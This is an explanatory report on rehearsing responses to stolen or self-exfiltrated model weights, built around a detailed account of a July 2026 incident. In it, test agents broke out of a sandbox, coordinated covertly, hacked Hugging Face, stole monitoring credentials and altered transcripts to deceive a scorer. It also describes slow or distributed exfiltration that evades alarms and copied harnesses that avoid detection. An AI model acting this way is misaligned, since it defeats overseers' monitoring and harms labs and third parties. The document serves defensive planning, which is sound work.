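# Rehearsing the response to stolen or self-exfiltrated AI model weights

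## What can happen to model weights, and what it means to rehearse a response

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. According to RAND, a US research institute, they encode the model's core capabilities. They are enormous matrices saved as files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of the most capable models mostly keep their weights secret. If a copy gets out, the developer cannot get it back. It can still take some useful steps, but most of them have to happen within hours, which is why it helps to plan and practise the response in advance.

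Weights usually sit in data centres, on or near the specialised chips that run them. Thiergart, co-leader of a task force on protecting labs from hostile states, noted in the talk *Security* (2025) that some labs also kept copies on researchers' own machines. Thiergart informally estimated that most leading labs could hold off amateurs, were only starting to cope with organised cybercriminals and disloyal insiders, and were far from able to stop a state that made them a priority target. That estimate dates from May 2025 and is based on one expert's conversations with the companies, but a lab that accepts anything like it has to plan for its defences failing.

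### Why a copy cannot be called back

A commercial model has two kinds of safeguard. The first is in the weights, because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. The second is ordinary software around the model, such as filters that screen requests, logs that staff can review and accounts that the company can close. The model can easily run without this software. OpenAI, for example, switches off some of the surrounding safeguards to measure a model's full hacking ability. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without any of that software.

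A copy of the weights keeps the model's trained refusals, but Thiergart pointed out that a thief can remove safety training. In the security company Irregular's experiments for *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), further training removed learned refusals from models whose weights are public.

The developer also cannot watch what happens next, because running a model requires no contact with the company that made it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, relied on this when it investigated a break-in during July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff analysed the evidence with GLM 5.2, a model with public weights, on the company's own machines, so no attacker data or credentials left the company. A thief running a stolen model would have the same privacy.

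The one real constraint on a thief is that running a large model takes a lot of expensive hardware. Someone without a data centre must rent or steal computing power, which gives cloud companies and chip owners some chance of noticing. This doesn't help much against a government with its own data centres.

### Five different events

Laws and policy papers often put these dangers under the heading "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions and found that they disagree on basic points. The International AI Safety Report, for instance, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A response team can't do much with a term like that at the start of an incident. It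 needs to know where the files are and who or what is running them, so it helps to name five narrower events:

- **Theft by an outsider.** Intruders use an engineer's password to download a checkpoint, which is one saved version of a model's weights.
- **Theft by an insider.** An employee with legitimate access copies a checkpoint to a personal drive before joining a competitor.
- **Accidental leak.** An administrator sets a storage folder to "public" by mistake and strangers download the contents.
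- **Self-exfiltration.** A model working as a coding agent copies its own weights to a server outside the lab's control.
- **Unauthorised run with the weights still in place.** An agent starts extra copies of itself on the lab's idle chips, where no one is monitoring it.

Autonomous replication is a further step, in which a model obtains computing power and runs more copies of itself without human help. Self-exfiltration doesn't guarantee replication, because a model could upload its weights to a server that lacks the chips to run them.

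Of the five, theft by outsiders has happened to at least one small company. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells text and image generation, and its image model was soon circulating on file-sharing networks. In the best-known intrusion at a leading lab, described in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a hacker took details from an employee discussion forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. The insider case that Thiergart cited, a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents, concerned chip designs, not model weights.

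Model weights have also leaked. In the most famous case, Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone deliberately posted the files for anyone to download.

Reports of "stolen models" need careful reading, because people can have access to a model without having a copy of its weights. In April 2026, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private Discord chat had been using Anthropic's Mythos model without permission, partly through one member's position as a contractor. That is serious, but a legitimate operator still controlled the machines running the model and could cut off the users.

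There is no publicly confirmed case of a model exfiltrating itself from a lab's control. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026), Sourbut classed full escape as still hypothetical, but wrote that AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and out of their test environments.

Unauthorised runs are the event with the most recent evidence. In the largest known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from other systems, and attacked Hugging Face. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that Anthropic models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies. Days later, Fortune (2026) described findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that agents running on Mythos had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence.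 A commentator in the same article objected to talk of models "going rogue", since in the Anthropic case the agents had been following human instructions. That is a fair point about blame, but the person on call has to stop the activity either way.

An unauthorised run may be no milder than a theft, even though the weights never leave the lab. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the July incident, argues that agents hidden inside an AI company could compromise the monitoring meant to find them. Meanwhile, the company would keep supplying computing power and training better models for them to recruit. Cotra expected agents to be capable of setting up such a hidden operation within about six months. This forecast is contested, but the mechanism is plausible enough that investigators shouldn't close a case just because the weights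 never left.

### The phases of a response, and where weights break the pattern

Most organisations already have a procedure for computer security incidents, and in the US the usual reference is a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The older version described a four-phase cycle, according to the audit firm Linford & Co. In April 2025 NIST replaced it with a third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), which drops the separate cycle and ties incident response to the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST (2025) stressed that all six matter during an incident. Roughly, the first three cover preparation, the last three cover the incident itself, and lessons feed back into all of them.

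For someone writing instructions, that comes down to six jobs: prepare, detect, analyse, contain, recover and learn. Stolen weights change nearly all of them.

To prepare, the lab has to know which model weights it holds. A frontier lab has many checkpoints of many models, and it can't protect or check copies it has forgotten about. In the July 2026 response, OpenAI reported that one family of models was locked down by 23 July, then found another checkpoint from that family on 29 July.

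Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the model keeps serving customers as usual. The lab has to detect the copying from indirect signs, such as an odd pattern of file access or a large flow of outgoing data. If it misses those signs, it finds out when the copy turns up somewhere.

**Analyse.** Staff then need to establish which checkpoint the thief reached and whether the whole file got out. If the files were encrypted, staff next need to check whether the thief also got the key. An encrypted copy is close to useless without its key, so if the key is safe, the lab still has a secret worth defending.

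**Contain.** Containment means the actions that stop an incident from growing, and it depends heavily on timing. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, a thief could copy out the full set of weights in about 27 minutes. At a hundredth of that speed, which a thief might choose to avoid attention, the transfer would take a little under two days. If the lab cuts the connection before the transfer finishes, it may keep the thief from getting the full weights. Cutting it later still protects the lab's other models and whatever else the intruder was after, but the lab can no longer reach the stolen copy.

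After self-exfiltration, responders may also have to deal with the escaped copy's own actions. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warned in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

**Recover.** The usual pattern fails outright at this step. If criminals encrypt a hospital's records, the hospital can restore them from good backups. Backups don't help a lab whose weights someone has copied, because the lab still has the data but has lost its secrecy. A company can make a stolen password worthless by replacing it, but a stolen model keeps working after the lab trains a new one. The stolen model's value fades as better models appear, but the lab has little influence over how fast.

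An unauthorised run inside the lab fits the ordinary pattern better. The lab owns the machines, so it can shut them down and rebuild them from clean software, provided it finds every copy.

In the **learn** phase, the team records what went wrong and fixes it. For stolen weights, the team shouldn't wait for recovery to finish before starting this phase, because in one sense recovery never finishes.

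### From discussion to full-scale exercise

A playbook is a written sequence of actions for one kind of incident, with a named owner for each action and rules for the decisions. An exercise tests whether people can follow it. The US government's common method, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), includes seven types of exercise. The first four below are discussions, and the last three require people to carry out actions.

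| Type | What participants do | An example with stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Hear a briefing and ask questions | The security team explains the playbook to executives |
| Workshop | Write something together | Engineers and lawyers draft the rule on who may shut down a model |
| Tabletop exercise | Say what they would do as a scenario unfolds | Managers learn that a checkpoint may be leaving the network and decide whether to cut the connection |
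| Game | Make moves, often in rival teams, and face the results | One team plays the lab, another plays a thief looking for hardware |
| Drill | Carry out a single procedure | An engineer revokes access keys on a duplicate system while a colleague times it |
| Functional exercise | Run the response in real time, with much of the outside world simulated | The response team works from live alerts while organisers play the cloud provider |
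| Full-scale exercise | Act with real staff and equipment, usually across several organisations | The lab, its cloud provider and a government agency all respond at once |

"Live drill" here means any exercise in which people carry out the actions on real or duplicate systems under time pressure. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) concentrates on two of the seven types, tabletop and functional exercises.

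Organisers move a scenario along with injects, which are pieces of new information that participants receive at set moments, such as a log entry showing a large upload or a call from a journalist who has heard a rumour. Good injects force participants to make a decision before they feel ready.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes ready-made exercise packages, and two rules from its manual for a campus emergency also suit exercises about model weights. The manual asks for an "open, no-fault environment" and tells players to respond using only the plans and equipment they already have (CISA, 2024). A lab that lets its staff imagine a monitoring tool they haven't built will overestimate how prepared it is.

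After the exercise, the evaluators who watched the discussion help draft an after-action report, which describes what the exercise revealed and what the organisation must fix. In CISA's planning handbook (2023), the draft goes to a meeting before the organisers finalise it and distribute it with an improvement plan. An after-action report is also worth writing after a real incident.

### Why practise at all

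Exercises take senior people away from other work, and a lab could reasonably ask whether a good written playbook would be enough. Playbooks have some expert support. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among possible improvements to AI security. They did not rank them in the top ten for importance, so the panel seems to have seen them as cheap and useful but not decisive. These rankings are expert opinions and don't measure how labs performed.

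Relying on the document alone is a problem because, at the transfer speeds above, an engineer who sees a suspicious upload may have less than half an hour to act. Cutting the connection could halt expensive training work or take a product offline, and the upload may turn out to be a routine backup, but waiting for certainty could mean losing the model. Someone must have the authority to cut the connection without further approval, and be willing to use it. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommended that developers set escalation rules and train on them regularly.

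Early decisions also rest on guesses about who is responsible. OpenAI's executives did not tell the FBI about the 2023 forum breach because, according to The Star, they thought the intruder was acting alone and knew of no link to another country's government. They may have been right, but investigators often identify an attacker only late in their work, and a lab whose weights are stolen may have to decide whether to call the authorities long before it knows who took them.

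The response also depends on people in different roles and organisations working together. The engineer who can cut the connection may not know which checkpoint is dangerous, and the researcher who does know may never have met the company's lawyers. Outside the lab, a cloud provider may have to find and stop a running copy, and a government may have to judge whether the theft threatens national security. Grance and colleagues wrote their guide for exercises within a single organisation and excluded large events involving several, so a lab could follow it closely without ever rehearsing with the cloud provider.

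## Learning from a real response: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The July 2026 incident is the best-documented case of an AI company trying to stop its own models. It was an unauthorised run, and nobody has shown that any weights left OpenAI. Even so, staff had to do much of what a weight theft would require: assess an odd signal, decide whether to halt valuable work, find every copy of a model and deal quickly with another company. In August OpenAI published a technical report that gives the times of many events to the minute, so outsiders can check how long each step took.

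OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an AI agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw. The agents escaped their sandbox by exploiting flaws in a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face. Most of this activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

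### The sequence

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another on the package service and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the package service | After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff let the test run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident and began rebuilding the service |
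| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | After an alert, OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | The two companies made the link, and OpenAI blocked the test entirely |
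| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |
| 23 July | | OpenAI had locked down the weights of the experimental model's family |
| 29 July | | OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint from that family |

OpenAI took 23 days to get from the June alert to containment. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, 11 days before the alert of 19 July. Nine days passed between the first containment measures and the discovery of the last checkpoint. These counts put containment on 20 July, as OpenAI does, although responders had begun stopping test runs the day before. The agents moved much faster, getting from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

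OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company learned of the attack a week after it happened. The alert on 19 July was about the agents' interference with OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have found out only when Hugging Face traced the traffic back.

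That alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 they controlled an underlying host machine, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and deleted the new administrator account early the next morning.

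The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The 5 July alert also fell on a Sunday, the 27 June alert on a Saturday, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began on a Saturday. OpenAI doesn't say whether staffing slowed the response, but one of the fixes Hugging Face listed is that a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A lab that rehearses only on weekday afternoons doesn't practice responding at the times when these events happened.

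### Warnings that staff saw

When the first alert came on 27 June, OpenAI's responders got the diagnosis largely right. They traced suspicious scanning of the internal network to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. One plausible explanation is that hacking looks normal during a hacking test. An agent that scans a network in a customer-service product is obviously misbehaving, but in ExploitGym, responders could take the same alert as a sign that a model was overdoing its assigned task. They could learn very little from the type of activity, so they needed a rule about where the agents could operate.

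A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counted this among the signals that the company missed or failed to act on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that the team decided not to halt work or tell anyone senior. OpenAI's own account says only that the team observed the activity, so the decision is Mowshowitz's inference. The inference is reasonable because OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

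Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack, because some of the attacking agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board was active. Ending one test run would not have removed what that model had learned. But it would have given someone a reason to ask why agents in separate sandboxes were talking to each other.

### A repair that left the cause in place

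On 5 July responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that someone had taken over the package service. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. That day and the next, they blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's developer. These steps would have been a decent response to an ordinary break-in.

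Closing the hole keeps the intruder out in an ordinary break-in, though, because the intruder is an outsider. Here OpenAI's own test had produced the intruder, and the company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

The responders treated the event as a software fault, and that view persisted for some time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood even the Hugging Face intrusion primarily as a security issue, and only later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Responders who see a software fault look for the flaw that let the intruder in. If they investigate the models' behaviour, they also ask what the agents were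 trying to do and whether they will try again by another route. A restart should wait until all these questions are answered.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. They didn't need a hidden foothold because they could create new credentials at any time.

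### Two companies, one incident

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it but not which model powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Three days later OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and they wanted Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had other evidence of the connection, including the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same outside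 storage account.

The delay did Hugging Face little harm, since it had already shut the agents out, but it may have harmed OpenAI more. If Hugging Face had found that network name by 17 July, and OpenAI had asked for technical traces instead of asking only about its own data, the companies could have made the link two days before the agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. It is sensible for a lab that runs hacking agents to ask whether its own agents could be behind any AI-driven attack in the news.

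### An inventory that kept growing

OpenAI described the checkpoint found on 29 July as "low-traffic", which may be why nobody found it earlier. By then OpenAI had also stopped training and running the experimental model and the models derived from it. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had updated its original disclosure to say that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted access to it. That may have been accurate, since the extra checkpoint belonged to the same family but might not have been the same model. But readers would have assumed that the search was over, when it ended a day later, as far as anyone knows. OpenAI hasn't reported that the checkpoint did any harm.

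The list of affected outsiders kept growing after July. The 28 July update mentioned four accounts on four services linked to the attack, and a few more from other tests. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a news report on the company's updates. Staff had also found 53 cases in which agents had posted users' images to hosting sites, and they were still searching old runs, working back month by month from July. Meta and Anthropic have also reported break-ins by their own models during testing.

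Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found one of the other episodes, in which AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. A lab that announces a final count of episodes in the first week will probably have to correct it.

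### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two independent groups to investigate: METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, took no payment and interviewed nine researchers. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' private reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. On their first visit they had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI supplied most of the others after the investigators pointed out gaps, and the investigators revised their findings substantially.

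This was unusually good access for outsiders, but it had firm limits. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything non-public. The investigators could request data but could not look through OpenAI's systems themselves or run the experimental model. The agreement did not cover how far the compromise extended, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled its response. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the response, with some corroboration from Hugging Face.

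There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warned that these agents made mistakes and might have been too charitable to the agents they were studying. The analysis used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. METR has separately proposed terms for future investigations.

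Wijk and colleagues, looking from outside, corrected one important point in OpenAI's July disclosure, which said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of meeting on the message board. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had earned the answers honestly. This changes where a responder would look next, because agents that want answers will go after datasets, while agents that want to fool a scorer may go after the lab's own records.

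### Altered records and models that refused to help

The agents did tamper with the records. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, there are places where the record shows one command but the computer ran another. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless the monitors rely on a separate record.

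OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after the agents gained administrator access to the cluster that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited much, but couldn't rule it out. Responders should therefore copy the evidence as early as they can, and compare an agent's transcript with records the agent couldn't have changed, such as network logs held on a separate system.

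Hugging Face had a different problem with its evidence. It wanted AI models to sort through a log of more than 17,000 events, but the first models it tried, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work". Their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. After Hugging Face switched to a model on its own machines, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

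The METR and Redwood team also ran into these filters, even while working inside OpenAI at its invitation, until OpenAI gave the team a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. The filters exist for good reasons, and a provider can't drop them for anyone who claims to be under attack, so companies need to arrange a solution beforehand. Hugging Face advises them to vet a capable model that they can run themselves. They can also seek approved access to a commercial provider's less restricted models, which OpenAI granted to Hugging Face only after the break-in.

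### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the text in which models reason before they act. When a monitor flags worrying activity, the system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

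The rule about pausing matters most, because staff would now need a reason to let the run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed one to stop it. If the same limits had applied to the alert on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:03, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. But an hour is still long enough for a thief with a fast connection to copy a two-terabyte checkpoint twice.

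OpenAI also promised to clarify decision rights, the written rules on who may order a disruptive step without further approval. The rules will cover pausing or ending activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a restart. The report doesn't specify who will make each decision. Several other changes were unfinished when OpenAI described them, including a tool to halt every test of a given type across the company and a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

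OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It may well be right, since the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, knowing what to look for, and does not say how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised in those weeks. The claim also covers only detection, not how staff would respond to an alert. Staff had already received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue.

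A similar event that month shows that a quick response is possible. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during its own tests of OpenAI models. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour. That hour doesn't include any time the agents were active before detection. Still, OpenAI took more than five times as long on 19 July just to begin stopping its tests.

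### Did any weights leave?

After the disclosure, some critics argued that OpenAI should have to show that no model had copied itself out. OpenAI had failed to notice for days that its agents were on the internet, so the critics weren't reassured by its silence about weights. Their argument didn't depend on an escape being likely. They compared AI labs with other safety-critical industries, where a company has to demonstrate that its product is safe and can't just say "probably fine" after an accident.

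The usual reply is that an agent runs its commands on one machine while the model runs on another, and the two exchange only text. The machines holding the weights are normally better guarded, often with limits on how much data can leave them, and labs have strong commercial reasons to guard them well. Breaking out of a sandbox therefore gets an agent no closer to its own weights unless it can also break into those machines.

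This is a good argument that an escape was unlikely, but it relies on a general picture of how labs work, and the agents got a long way into this particular lab. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster and collected credentials for several internal systems. OpenAI says it later removed copies of the affected checkpoints from their "original research locations". The dispute depends on whether any of the stolen credentials could have opened those locations, which OpenAI does not say.

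Neither report establishes whether any weights left OpenAI. OpenAI describes locking the weights down and starting to change their encryption keys, but doesn't say whether any had left. It did report other negative findings, such as that the incident did not affect customer data. Wijk and colleagues could not have answered the question, because the extent of the compromise was outside their remit and the period they covered ended six days before the agents' deepest known intrusion into OpenAI.

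The size of the files gives some reassurance. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives for the incident was 731 megabytes, and a two-terabyte checkpoint is more than 2,700 times larger. A transfer of two terabytes ought to show up in network records. OpenAI can't prove conclusively that nothing left, but it could let an independent reviewer examine those records and the logs of who had opened the weight files. In ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had asked for broader disclosure, urging OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study. A confidential review would be easier for a company to accept, and it is a modest request given what the agents reached on 19 July.

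The review would also have to cover the agent's harness, the ordinary program that passes instructions to the model and carries out its actions. A harness is small and easy to copy. A copy running on an outside server with stolen credentials could keep using the model on the lab's own machines, and the logs for the weight files would show nothing unusual.

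## Writing the playbook for stolen or leaked weights

Little published guidance covers what a lab should do after someone takes its weights. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about preventing theft but left planning for the aftermath outside the scope of its study. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, includes "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage" among the examples of playbooks in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), but the document's six sample playbooks cover other attacks, such as poisoned training data. A lab therefore has to write most of this playbook itself. A workable version has nine steps.

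| Step | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the files are the lab's | Engineer who keeps the inventory of checkpoints | Is this a stolen copy or a look-alike? |
| Establish which checkpoint, and how much of it | The same engineer, with network staff | Does the thief have enough to run the model? |
| Stop the outflow | On-call security engineer | Cut the connection, slow it or leave it open? |
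| Preserve evidence | Forensics lead | What must staff copy before they change anything? |
| Replace credentials | Infrastructure lead | Which ones now, and which all together later? |
| Assess what the holder can do | Team that tests models for dangerous abilities | How severe is this? |
| Seek removal of public copies | Lawyers | Which hosts to ask, and when to give up? |
| Warn those at risk | Incident commander | Whom to tell before the facts are certain? |
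| Inform the public | Communications staff, with legal approval | When, and how much? |

This order suits a lab that learns of a theft when a copy turns up somewhere. If the first sign is an alarm about a transfer still under way, staff should stop the transfer before working out what was in it.

During a theft, the on-call engineer should be able to cut the network connection alone and tell the incident commander, the one person running the response, afterwards. On a connection of one gigabit per second, every ten minutes spent looking for a lawyer lets out another 75 gigabytes. CoSAI's sample table of responsibilities makes the commander accountable for taking a model offline, and has the commander consult the lawyers about it. That makes sense for a chatbot that has started giving harmful answers, but a stolen copy keeps running after the lab takes the original offline, so the urgent decision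 in a theft is whether to cut the connection.

### Is it the lab's model, and how much of it?

If staff can get hold of the suspect files, they can start by computing each file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and comparing it with the hashes in the lab's inventory. An exact match shows that the file is a copy of the lab's, but a mismatch doesn't rule out theft, because a thief who retrains the model slightly or stores its numbers less precisely changes every hash. Engineers then have to compare the shapes of the matrices and a sample of the values with those of the lab's model. The values in a lightly modified copy will still be close to the original's, which would not be expected if another company had trained the model separately.

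Proving theft is much harder when the suspect model runs behind somebody else's website and the lab can see only its answers. Similar answers aren't proof, because a developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a process called distillation, and get similar behavior without anyone touching the original files. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

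Headlines can blur the difference between distillation and stolen weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), a machine-written summary, uses "theft" for an accusation that firms had extracted Claude's abilities through large networks of accounts. A lab stops distillation by finding and closing the accounts. If it mistakes distillation for stolen files, it could spend days searching its network for a nonexistent intruder.

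Once staff know the files are real, they need to find out how much the thief has. Labs usually store a large checkpoint as many separate files, so the access logs can show which ones the intruder opened. That gives an upper limit on the loss, which staff can check against the volume of outgoing traffic. A partial copy usually won't run, but an intruder who has 60 per cent of a checkpoint needs only the other 40 per cent, so a lab that interrupts a transfer should guard that checkpoint more closely.

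### How long the lab has

The copying time is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by the connection speed. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying them at one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds. The table also shows the same model at four bits per parameter.

| Outbound speed | 1 terabyte | Same model at 4 bits (0.5 terabytes) | Share of 1 terabyte gone after an hour |
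|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 45% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 4.5% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 0.45% |

Detection, decision and the cut all have to fit inside the copying time. Suppose a monitor needs an hour to recognise an unusual upload, the alert takes five minutes to reach an engineer, the engineer takes 30 minutes to decide and the cut takes ten. After that hour and 45 minutes, 79 per cent of the terabyte would have been copied at one gigabit per second, compared with 8 per cent at 100 megabits per second.

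For comparison, on 19 July 2026 OpenAI stopped its first tests five hours and 34 minutes after an alert. In that time, a thief could have copied the whole terabyte two and a half times over a one-gigabit connection, or a quarter of it at 100 megabits.

Limiting outbound traffic therefore gives responders time that better staffing can't. RAND recommended physical limits on bandwidth between the networks that hold weights and the outside world, but listed them among the advanced measures that might take years to put in place. The limit can be tight on machines that only serve customers. A server that generates 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, at about four bytes each, sends out roughly a third of a megabit per second. If the lab caps the server at ten times that rate, copying a terabyte from it takes 29 days. Research machines are harder to limit, because staff have good reasons to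 move whole checkpoints between data centres.

These figures are less reassuring if the thief copies the model in pieces. A thousand servers, each staying under the limit just described, could together send out the terabyte in 42 minutes. The thief could instead take ten gigabytes a day for 100 days, at an average of less than one megabit per second, and no alarm based on a single day's traffic would go off. The US Justice Department alleged a similarly slow theft in 2024, when it accused a Google engineer of uploading AI trade secrets to a personal account over about a year. Monitoring therefore has to cover total traffic across all machines and over months, as well as the traffic on each connection.

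Compression also makes the estimate less reliable. Ordinary file compression saves little space because the numbers in a model look almost random, but reducing their precision can make the model several times smaller, with some loss of quality. The thief would have to do the conversion inside the lab's network, which uses computing power and might set off an alarm. Even so, the lab should base its time budget on the smallest version worth stealing. The estimate also doesn't apply to someone in the building who copies the weights onto a one-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket.

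### Cut the connection or watch the intruder

Security teams sometimes leave a known intruder in place for a while because the intruder may have several ways in. If responders close only the one they can see, the intruder learns of the discovery and switches to another. Watching can show how far the break-in goes and who is behind it, but it can also give the intruder time to finish a theft.

OpenAI had to make a similar choice about an insider in October 2026. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged one of its engineers with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), OpenAI found the device on about 30 September, told the FBI and gradually disabled the engineer's access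 during the investigation. On 5 October the engineer allegedly returned and looked behind the television where the device had been hidden. Security staff found a second recorder in the engineer's bag that day, and the FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October.

By waiting, OpenAI seems to have gained evidence it would have lost by dismissing the engineer immediately. But removing access gradually may let a suspect keep some of it for days, and OpenAI hasn't said in what order it removed the engineer's permissions. Access to weights should go first, because a leak of weights can't be undone. Email and a building pass can wait if investigators don't want to alert the suspect.

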